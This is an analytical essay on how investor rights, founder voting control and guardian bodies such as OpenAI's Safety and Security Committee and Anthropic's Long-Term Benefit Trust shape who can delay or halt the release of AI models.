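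Entrepreneurs controlled 47% of boards at the first financing. After the second, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who could break a tie between the two sides. By the fourth financing, investors controlled 62% of boards. Dilution explains part of this change, but a shift toward investors remained after Ewens and Malenko adjusted for ownership.

They argue that independent directors serve as mediators early in a start-up's life. A company was 19% more likely to have an independent director with a tie-breaking vote if its first financing round included at least one venture firm with an unusually strong record of replacing chief executives. These directors resemble a guardian body in that neither investors nor founders control them. But their task is to settle disputes between the two, and both might favour releasing a product that endangers other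 people.

Board seats matter more than vetoes because directors can start a transaction or replace an executive, whereas the holder of a protective provision can only block what others propose. For example, an investor with a veto over new financing could block funding for a rushed AI model but would need the board's support to order more testing.

Preferred investors usually lose their special rights when the company goes public. In 95% of Kaplan and Stromberg's rounds, the investors' stock would convert automatically into common stock if certain conditions were met, almost always a public offering of sufficient size or price. The median contract required an offer price three times what the investors had paid. An investor who had bought at $10 a share would have to convert if the company listed at $30, but could keep its preferred rights if it listed at $20. A threefold gain over four years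 is a return of about 31% a year.

Investors often convert their preferred stock to common stock below the agreed price too. Broughman and Fried (2013), in *Carrots & Sticks*, explain that preferred stock rarely survives a listing because public-market buyers resist it. Conversion ends the liquidation preference, the reserved board seats and the vetoes. The investors keep the ordinary votes on their common stock, which can be a large block, but they usually start selling it. The chief executive then faces less direct oversight because many small shareholders replace a few large ones.

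In ordinary venture finance, investors gain control by providing new money and lose much of that control when their shares convert. Many companies never reach conversion, though. By the end of 1999, after an unusually good period for public offerings, 25% of the companies in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample had gone public and another 13% had been sold.

### What investors receive in a sale

A sale tests whether contractual rights hold up when founders and investors disagree. *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms* (Broughman and Fried, 2010) examined 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004 for an average of $55 million. Investors kept their preferred stock in 42 of the sales, and in 31 of those their liquidation preferences exceeded the sale price. Under those contracts, the founders and other common shareholders would have received nothing.

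The investors usually collected what the contracts promised. In 11 of the 50 sales, however, they gave up an average of $3.7 million to the common shareholders, about 11% of what they were due. Across all 50 companies, the investors received an average of 97.7% of their entitlement.

Investors controlled the board in 29 of the companies. When they lacked a board majority, they gave up about $1.5 million more to common shareholders, other things being equal. They also gave up about $1.6 million more in companies incorporated in California, where the law gave common shareholders more power to obstruct a sale.

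Broughman and Fried's 2013 paper also counted other payments made in the same 50 sales. Executives received special bonuses in 16 of them, averaging $1.63 million. In 45% of the sales, investors gave bonuses to executives, extra money to common shareholders, or both, at an average cost of 9% of the sale price. Threats were much rarer. By the time of the sale, 60% of the founders had lost their positions, but Broughman and Fried found no evidence that investors had dismissed them to make the sale easier.

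These payments support the assumption in economic models that investors can buy a founder's consent, and suggest that the price rises when investors have less formal control. Founders who oppose the sale of their company are often worried about losing their job or getting a low payout, and money can make up for both. Consent to release a dangerous AI model might be harder to buy, because paying the founder would not make the model safer.

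The sample has limits even as evidence about sales. Broughman and Fried found contact details for founders or executives at 141 companies, of which 57 agreed to take part and 50 supplied enough data. The sales also took place several years after the technology bubble burst, and venture investors' heavy losses could have worsened conflicts over who would be paid.

### Whether the terms affect a company's success

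Comparing companies with different contracts can be misleading. If start-ups with strict investor terms fail more often, the terms may have hurt them, or investors may have imposed those terms on start-ups that already looked weak. Strong investors can also demand terms that favor them because they bring experience and contacts, and the benefits of that help could make the terms look more useful than they are.

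Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2019), in *Venture Capital Contracts*, tried to separate these effects. They collected more than 10,000 first financing rounds from 2002 to 2015 and had enough detail to analyse 1,695 to 2,581 contracts, depending on how they measured success. In their model, founders and investors search for each other, and each decides whether to make a deal or keep looking. A good founder may happen to meet a mediocre investor first and settle for that offer. This element of chance helps the researchers estimate how a contract affects companies of similar quality.

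By one estimate, a start-up's value is highest when the investor receives 15% of the equity, a stake that preferred rights make worth 28% of the company. In practice, the average investor receives 40% of the equity, worth nearly half of the company, and the average deal produces only 83% of the highest possible value. The investor gains from these terms even though they reduce the company's value. A company that would be worth $100 million under the best contract would be worth $83 million under the average one, but the investor's stake would be worth about $40 million instead of $28 million.

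Of the other terms Ewens and colleagues examined, participating preferred stock lowered the average start-up's chance of success the most. Investor board seats lowered it by about a third as much, though they raised it in some deals. Ewens and colleagues do not conclude that venture investment itself destroys value, because a better investor can add more than these terms take away. Their estimates depend on the search model being roughly right.

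None of these samples shows how investor control affects safety. The researchers measured sale proceeds, further financing or successful exits, and a company could do well on all three while harming outsiders. Few of the start-ups posed dangers on the scale that frontier AI developers warn about. Of Kaplan and Stromberg's companies, 42% were information technology and software businesses and 15% were biotechnology and medical companies. The biotechnology and medical companies often needed a regulator's approval before selling a product, so founders and investors did not make safety decisions alone.

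The samples also overrepresent certain kinds of investor and company. Kaplan and Stromberg obtained their contracts from firms they knew and believed to be better than average. We can also learn little from a round of a few million dollars about investors such as Amazon, which put billions into Anthropic while also selling it computing power.

### Founder control at AI companies

Founders were gaining power in venture-backed companies well before the AI boom. Investors controlled 60% of boards after the second financing round among start-ups first financed in 2003, but only about 25% among those first financed in 2013. Founder control almost doubled over the same period. Ewens and Malenko attribute the change partly to a growing supply of investment money, which let founders bargain for better terms.

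Lower costs also helped founders keep control. When Amazon introduced its cloud computing service in 2006, start-ups no longer had to buy as much hardware. Ewens and Malenko found that investors became less likely to control the boards of the kinds of start-up that benefited most, compared with others. Some founders of frontier AI developers have also obtained more control, even though training a model requires enormous amounts of capital, which should let investors demand more control themselves. These founders could do so because so many investors are competing for a few companies. In mid-2025, private funds worldwide had $4.63 trillion available to invest, according to figures from the data company PitchBook that Goodwin cites.

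Goodwin, a law firm that advises on AI venture deals, reports that founders in the most competitive ones now ask for a package of super-voting stock, their own vetoes and narrower investor vetoes, and do so in earlier rounds than founders used to. Some obtain a majority of the board seats, or seats that carry extra votes, and keep these rights after leaving their jobs. A founder could therefore resign as chief executive and still control the board that chooses a successor. Goodwin gives no figures on how common these terms are, but says they appear only in a narrow part of the market and that standard investor protections remain the norm elsewhere.

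A more extreme arrangement reportedly arose at Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* (Garfinkle, 2025) relays a report by the technology publication The Information on a planned $2 billion financing, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, that would value the seven-month-old company at $10 billion. Under the deal, Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other four directors one each.

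The founding team would also receive shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary shares. Founders with 100 votes per share need about 1% of a company's stock to outvote everyone else, compared with just over 9% if they have ten votes per share. Thinking Machines declined to comment and Andreessen Horowitz did not respond, so these details rest on The Information's account of a deal still under negotiation.

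Investors might accept such terms because they expect to recover their money even if the company fails. Don Butler, a venture investor whom Garfinkle quotes, suggested that a larger company would probably pay enough to hire Murati's team to cover the investors' liquidation preference. Investors would have a chance at a huge gain with little risk of loss. This resembles Hart's explanation for why investors with safe claims can do without control. Nnamdi Okike, another investor, doubted that the arrangement would spread, because it leaves the other directors with no real say in decisions such as when to sell the company.

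Founders may also lose these powers in a later round. Garfinkle notes that new investors are likely to ask for more traditional terms if the company's performance has been mediocre. Kaplan and Stromberg found that about 30% of later rounds in their sample changed some right from an earlier contract. A founder who needs another large investment before the company can make a profit may therefore have less lasting control than the original documents suggest.

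Elon Musk has voting control of SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. His votes let him elect SpaceX's directors, which gives him power over xAI too. Outside investors in either company would need his support, or a specific contractual right, to change how xAI trains and releases models.

### Whether a safety body can bind these founders

A founder with this much control can delay a model that every investor wants released, or release one that every other director considers too dangerous. An ordinary safety committee would not prevent such a release, because it answers to the board. At Thinking Machines, the reported terms would let Murati win any board vote on whether to follow a committee's advice or close the committee down.

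A safety body could bind a founder who controls both the board and the shareholder vote if the charter required the body's consent before a release. The body would also need a say over changes to the charter, because the founder could otherwise usually remove the requirement. A contract with an outside party might also work if that party was willing to enforce it. Regulators could impose a limit without the founder's agreement.

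Garfinkle describes no safety body with powers of this kind at Thinking Machines. Musk's voting control alone does not show whether SpaceX has one, but forming a committee would not by itself make the directors he can elect an independent check on him. Anthropic's founders also cast a majority of the general shareholder vote, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors.

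## Profit shares and the nonprofit's control at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders planned a safety veto before they announced the organisation. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI later published, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". That board was to run a nonprofit without investors. OpenAI added a for-profit company in 2019 and restructured it in 2025, and each time it had to settle what its investors could demand.

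### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI created a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. The nonprofit controlled the partnership as its general partner, while investors and employees became limited partners with a claim on the partnership's profits. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cap the returns of first-round investors at 100 times their investment. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

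An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. In the table, that $10 million buys a claim to 1% of all the profits the partnership pays out, a share chosen only for illustration.

| Total profits paid out | 1% share with no cap | With a 100-times cap | With a 10-times cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| $50bn | $500m | $500m | $100m |
| $100bn | $1bn | $1bn | $100m |
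| $300bn | $3bn | $1bn | $100m |

On these terms, the 100-times cap makes no difference until the partnership has paid out $100 billion. Until then, the investor has the same reason as an ordinary shareholder to want a lucrative model released. The cap is generous by venture capital standards, since a hundredfold return over ten years is about 58% a year.

OpenAI expected to cap investors' returns at lower multiples in later rounds. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, notes that OpenAI negotiated the later caps with each investor, and cites Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was in "single digits now". Microsoft did not take part in the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so that round's hundredfold cap did not apply to it.

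The 2019 announcement put the nonprofit last in line for profits but did not rank the investors. *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a reconstruction by the analyst firm Sacra, shows the earliest investors and employees being paid first, then Microsoft, then the nonprofit. That order is plausible, but the reconstruction is weaker evidence than the partnership agreement would be.

Every OpenAI investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI also told them it might merge with another organisation to avoid a dangerous race, even if they received nothing. Unlike a protective provision, these terms gave investors no power to block a decision, and they made it harder for investors to complain if the nonprofit gave up profits for safety.

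Under the partnership's rules, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. A decision to delay a profitable model would seem to fall under that restriction. The eight directors in March 2019 included three employees and Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors.

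### Microsoft's claims on revenue and technology

In July 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a given technology and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. By his account, OpenAI could withhold a dangerous model from its main investor.

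Microsoft later obtained firmer rights. By 2025 it had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI, along with a share of OpenAI's revenue. The companies revised these terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2025; OpenAI, 2026).

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | 32.5%, leaving out recent funding rounds | About 27% | Still a major shareholder |
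| Licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI | Extended to 2032, including models built after AGI | To 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | Until an expert panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Who could declare AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to the panel | No longer matters for the payments |
| Computing | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No such right, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250bn of cloud services | Microsoft is the primary provider, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud |

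The AGI clause could have limited an investor's control, because it would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology when that technology became most powerful. But how well it worked as a limit depended on how AGI was defined. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. An extremely dangerous system that could not generate those profits would not have met that test.

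The AGI clause also gave both companies a financial interest in a technical judgement. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, so a later verification would have meant more money for Microsoft at OpenAI's expense. The April 2026 amendment made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", two months after the companies had jointly said that the definition of AGI was unchanged. Willison takes the amendment to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

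However, a fixed end date may make Microsoft less willing to accept a pause in releases. When the payments had no set end, a pause would have postponed some of Microsoft's income. Now, if a pause pushes sales past 2030, Microsoft loses its share of them unless OpenAI has already paid up to the cap. Microsoft also owns a large part of OpenAI, so it would weigh that loss against any harm a rushed release might do to the value of its stake.

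Microsoft's observer on OpenAI's board had even less formal power. Fortune (2024) reports that Microsoft gave up the role after seven months, telling OpenAI that it was confident in the company's direction. OpenAI replaced the role with regular meetings for investors and partners. Competition authorities in Brussels and London were examining such partnerships at the time.

### The joint Deployment Safety Board

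Microsoft may once have come closer than any other investor to sharing a safety veto. In a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran with OpenAI. The two companies had set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. Staff documented the risks they found, how they measured them and what they did about them. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then ran a separate review of its own products.

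Microsoft described this process but did not list the board's members, give a voting rule or say that either company could stop the other. The board had a veto only if a release required its approval.

The best-documented test of the board suggests that it could not enforce a requirement that it clear models before deployment. In 2022 Microsoft tried GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an investigation by The New Yorker, which reported that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also testified in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed the model before the board evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* recounts that she did not think GPT-4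 posed a huge risk but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

In this case the investor avoided the check. It had a product to launch and the means to launch it, while the reported objection came from the developer. The episode therefore gives little support to the idea that a large investor with a seat on a safety body will provide a second check on releases. The October 2025 announcement and California's agreement with OpenAI that month both omit the joint board, and the agreement gives the power to halt releases to a different body.

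### The 2025 recapitalisation

By 2024 OpenAI wanted to replace the capped partnership with a company that could issue ordinary stock, and some of its funding depended on the change. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

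The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, in October 2025, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The recapitalisation removed the profit caps. Microsoft held roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The Foundation received a stake of around a quarter, worth $130 billion at the time, and employees and other investors held the rest.

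The Foundation controls OpenAI through a separate class of shares, Class N. (At Anthropic, Class N stock carries almost no votes.) According to OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors while it holds Class N stock. It can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so other shareholders may also have it.

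The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue more Class N shares. With narrow exceptions for Class B stock, it needs the same approval to create shares that vote on directors. Venture investors negotiate similar protective provisions, but here a nonprofit holds them and uses them partly against investors. A new investor cannot buy the right to elect directors unless the Foundation agrees. The exceptions suggest that Class B stock carries some vote on directors, perhaps one that would matter only if the Foundation's own board decided to give up its Class N shares.

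Unlike the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, called this a critical foundational requirement and noted that it covers every action of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Directors therefore cannot easily avoid the rule by calling a matter commercial once the committee has taken it up.

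The rule may still permit more than it seems to. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and a director could sincerely believe that a quick release serves that mission by funding better research or by keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival.

### The committee's power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has a direct safety veto over releases. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Under the memorandum, the company and the Foundation must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

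Directors had a similar power before the recapitalisation. In December 2023 OpenAI published guidelines that let its board hold back a model that executives had judged safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). OpenAI could rewrite those guidelines itself, but the newer power rests on a contract between the company and the Foundation and on an agreement with a state, which neither side can end alone.

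The committee's power over training is less certain. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right might cover a decision to begin or continue a training run. But the memorandum mentions halting only in connection with releases. A model can cause harm before its release if the company uses it internally or loses control of it during training.

Microsoft's licence may create another gap, because the committee has authority over OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, which do not include Microsoft. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research covered models meant only for internal use, and its rights to models built after AGI came with "appropriate safety guardrails" that the announcement did not define. If the committee halted a model that Microsoft was entitled to use, the outcome would depend on contract terms that the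 two companies left out of their announcements, and the test in India shows why such terms matter.

### How independent the committee is

The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation who does not sit on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post when the recapitalisation took effect. The undertakings required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. All the others may serve on both boards. If the Foundation had eight directors, six could also sit on the company's board, and the committee's other members could come from those six.

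Serving on both the committee and the company's board does not give these directors conflicting legal duties on safety, since the mission-only rule applies to them in both roles. It may also help them, because company directors learn about a planned release early. But they could be reviewing a plan they had already approved. Only the chair must be separate from the company, and the other members could outvote the chair because the power to halt a release belongs to the committee as a whole.

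Kolter has strong rights to information. These matter because, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a supervisor who knows less than management tends to approve what management proposes. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors receive, including any safety information. But these rights depend on what executives choose to send the directors. If a worrying test result never reached the company's board, these rights would not entitle Kolter to see it, and he would have to rely on the committee's general power to review safety practices.

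The Foundation's board can also change the committee's authority, but it must notify California's attorney general before making a material change. It must give him at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control of the company, a new mission or a reduction in the Foundation's Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a proposal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not give him a veto, though he could go to court, where OpenAI would have to defend the change. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

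Some of the other safeguards depend on the company they are meant to restrain. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer train the directors who serve on both boards in their duties to the mission. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies but has no equivalent of the 2019 rule that barred directors with a financial stake from voting on conflicts.

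Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but his return within days supports Weissman's broader doubt. The nonprofit's legal powers are now more detailed than they were then, but they still depend on directors who are willing to use them against the company's executives, investors and staff.

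### What the Foundation stands to lose from caution

The Foundation's stake gives it a financial reason to favour profitable releases. This conflict predates 2025, because under the capped structure the nonprofit was due all profit above the caps. If the company had become very successful, the nonprofit would have had more to gain from further growth than any investor.

In the release example used earlier, a company earns 100 if it releases a model and 70 if it delays, and release causes harm of 60. If the company still owes its investors 200 under their caps, the nonprofit receives nothing either way, so any concern about the harm would lead it to delay. If the remaining caps total only 60, the nonprofit receives 40 from release and 10 from delay. It then gains 30 by releasing, and will delay only if it counts each unit of harm as a loss of more than 0.5. If the nonprofit instead receives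 a plain 26% of the earnings, it gains 7.8 by releasing, and will delay only if it counts each unit of harm as a loss of more than 0.13.

The recapitalisation therefore gave the Foundation a moderate financial interest in every commercial decision. Under the old structure, its interest would have been negligible until profits reached the caps and very large after that. Which structure is safer depends on when the dangerous decisions come. If the most dangerous models are also the most profitable, the old structure would have put the nonprofit under greater financial temptation when its judgement mattered most. If profits never reached the caps, the old structure would have been safer.

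The mission-only rule should exclude the Foundation's financial interest, since the Foundation is a stockholder. In practice, that interest is hard to separate from the mission, because the Foundation can spend the proceeds of its shares on charitable work. A director might therefore see a fall in their value as damage to the mission. At an $852 billion valuation, a 10% drop would reduce the value of a 22% stake by about $19 billion.

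### The lawsuit, the new money and the postponed listing

Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it in 2024 for breaching its charitable purpose. He asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring and remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. A claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed for the same reason. An antitrust question about the two companies' fundraising remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

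The verdict left the restructuring in place without deciding whether OpenAI had adhered to its mission, and Musk said he would appeal. The trial evidence about the mission included a deposition in which Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, described safety as a lower priority after OpenAI added a for-profit entity. Tasha McCauley, another former director, echoed her concerns, Courthouse News reports. Their testimony is informed, but it is not neutral, because both were on the losing side of the 2023 dispute.

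In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to an OpenAI funding round, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The round closed in March at $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion including the new money. If it diluted every holder equally and nothing else changed, the Foundation's 26% stake would have fallen to about 22%. The Foundation would have kept its power to appoint directors, because that power comes from the Class N shares.

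Amazon has now invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has some of the diversified investor's interest in restraint. But it also sells computing power, which gives it a reason to want both companies to keep training.

In November OpenAI reportedly received a further $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion. It had aimed to raise at least $30 billion at a higher valuation but scaled back as AI stocks fell, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The figures come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment. Each new round of this size gives investors another chance to withhold money over a safety delay, even though they do not elect the directors.

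Altman has used a similar argument to explain why OpenAI will not list its shares in 2026. According to *OpenAI ne zaman halka arz olacağını açıkladı*, a Turkish news report from Yeniçağ, he told reporters that Wall Street's short-term expectations could conflict with slowing down for safety. He added that OpenAI would not stop developing frontier models, and that postponing a listing too long could also do harm.

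Market conditions may also explain the postponement. In June, months before Altman cited safety, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027 because technology stocks were volatile, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). Both reasons may be genuine, but given the earlier report, the postponement is weak proof that OpenAI gave up money for safety. A listing would not by itself let public shareholders appoint directors, because the Foundation would keep that power through its Class N stock. But the share price would fall when the company disappointed shareholders, and employees paid in stock would lose money too.

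## The trust, the founders and the public shareholders at Anthropic

Anthropic went public the same year OpenAI postponed its own listing. Anthropic's guardian body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, exercises power mainly by choosing directors, but accounts of the listing differ on how many it can choose on its own.

### Who could elect the directors

The documents for Anthropic's first investment round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. When Anthropic presented the finished trust in 2023, it said it had spent the intervening time testing the legal design. A new class of stock, Class T, let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, giving the trustees a majority within four years however much it raised. Anthropic also created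 a board seat for investors in its Series C and later rounds to fill.

By early October 2026 the board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) used the company's charter to work out who had chosen each director. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the right to fill the other four seats. It had chosen Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and the fourth seat was vacant.

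When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026, it said that trust-appointed directors now made up most of the board, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor. The trust lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps, who held its fourth seat, resigned. Its appointees then held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have regained their majority by naming a replacement, but five months later they had not done so.

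The listing removed the preferred investors' seat. According to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on a draft of the filing, the Amodeis and a third director not yet named would hold the three seats elected by common shareholders, and the trust would elect the other four directors.

| Who elects directors | At the trust's creation in 2023 | Early October 2026 | After the listing of 19 November 2026 |
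|---|---|---|---|
| The trust | 1 of 5, due to rise to 3 | 4 of 7, with one seat vacant | 3 of 7, and a fourth that reportedly needs a board committee's consent |
| Preferred investors | 1 | 1 | None |
| Other shareholders | 3 | 2 | 3, whom the founders can choose |

Preferred investors usually lose their reserved board seats when a company goes public. But at Anthropic, the founders also gained the power to fill the extra seat through a special share with more votes than all other shareholders combined.

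### The seventh director

Anthropic stated in its October filing that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects only three directors. The trust also nominates a seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, which may be why the filing says "generally". According to HeadTopics, the founders are expected to control the committee.

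The HeadTopics article is weak evidence on its own, because the site's staff and AI software compiled it from another outlet's story, but two other accounts are consistent with it. The blogger thezvi, who read the filing closely, also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest. A Reuters report carried by KSL adds that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee.

The accounts are compatible if the seventh director holds a Class T seat that the trust cannot fill alone. The trust would then nominally have four of the seven seats, but it would control only three by itself and would have to agree with the committee on a candidate for the fourth.

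A founder was able to join that committee because Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from its usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of its board. The trust's formal majority therefore allows a founder to help choose the directors who will complete that majority.

If the trust and the committee cannot agree, the seat may stay empty, leaving three directors on each side. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive would break a tie, so the founders would win if the listing charter kept that rule. Without the rule, a tied board could not order anything new, so executives could go ahead with a release they already had authority to make.

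### What the founders' 50.1% decides

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and three of them carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes Class T directors | None |
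| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters | None |

Amazon and Google own about two-thirds of the Class N stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put another 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. Most of the Class E votes go to employees who have pledged shares to charity, in proportion to their pledges, according to thezvi.

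Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus, says that Anthropic recalculates the weight of the single Class F share for each vote so that it always equals 50.1%. Issuing more Class A stock doesn't dilute it. Founder LLC has seven members with one vote each, so any four can usually decide how to cast the whole 50.1%, though some decisions need a larger majority. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

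The founders' control does not depend on how much stock they keep. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still take part in directing the Class F vote. At the offer price, that founder would keep about $400 million of stock. For now, each founder's Class A shares carry a further 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express. If all seven founders vote the same way, they cast about 61% of the total vote.

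The Class F share lets the founders elect the three directors outside the trust's group, decide shareholder proposals, and block a merger that needs a shareholder vote. Anthropic has warned that its structure could hinder an unwanted takeover or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

The 50.1% does not let the founders elect the trust's directors or directly decide whether Anthropic releases a model. The founders influence releases mainly as executives and directors.

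The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concluded that public shareholders would have "zero voice in how the company is run", which is nearly true while the founders agree. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This lets public investors settle a dispute among the founders, though they have no way to cause one. For example, if the founders are deadlocked over a proposal and 70% of the Class A votes support it, it also receives 70% of the Class F votes and passes.

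### How the trust can be overruled

Anthropic's original design for the trust, as the company described it in 2023, included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained seats. Anthropic reasoned that the structure was an experiment and should be easier to change early on than later, when the stakes were higher.

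The trust's legal advisers described two other routes for making changes in their post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. The same procedures applied to changes to the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company. The lawyers presented the supermajority route as a protection for stockholders against the trustees.

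The size of the supermajority is harder to establish. The Financial Times reportedly put it at 85% of the voting power. A blogger who obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 found that it sets voting thresholds for changing the trust's terms. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the blogger called them the only new information of moderate importance and remained concerned that the trust might be powerless.

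By October 2026 the charter seemed to protect the trust better. loops found no provision in it that would let other shareholders override the trust. Under the charter, converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. loops still presumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust under the separate trust agreement. The lawyers' account supports that view, since it describes an amendment procedure in the trust agreement as well as in the charter. Shareholders might therefore be able to change or dissolve the trust without changing the Class T share it holds.

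thezvi reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust after the listing. The limited voting rights of Class E stock would be consistent with this. But the reading is hard to reconcile with an 85% threshold based on general shareholder votes. The founders have about 61% of those votes, so they would need another 24 points from other Class A holders, who have only 39. Either the post-listing procedure has a lower threshold, or it gives the employees' Class E stock much more weight than it has in ordinary votes.

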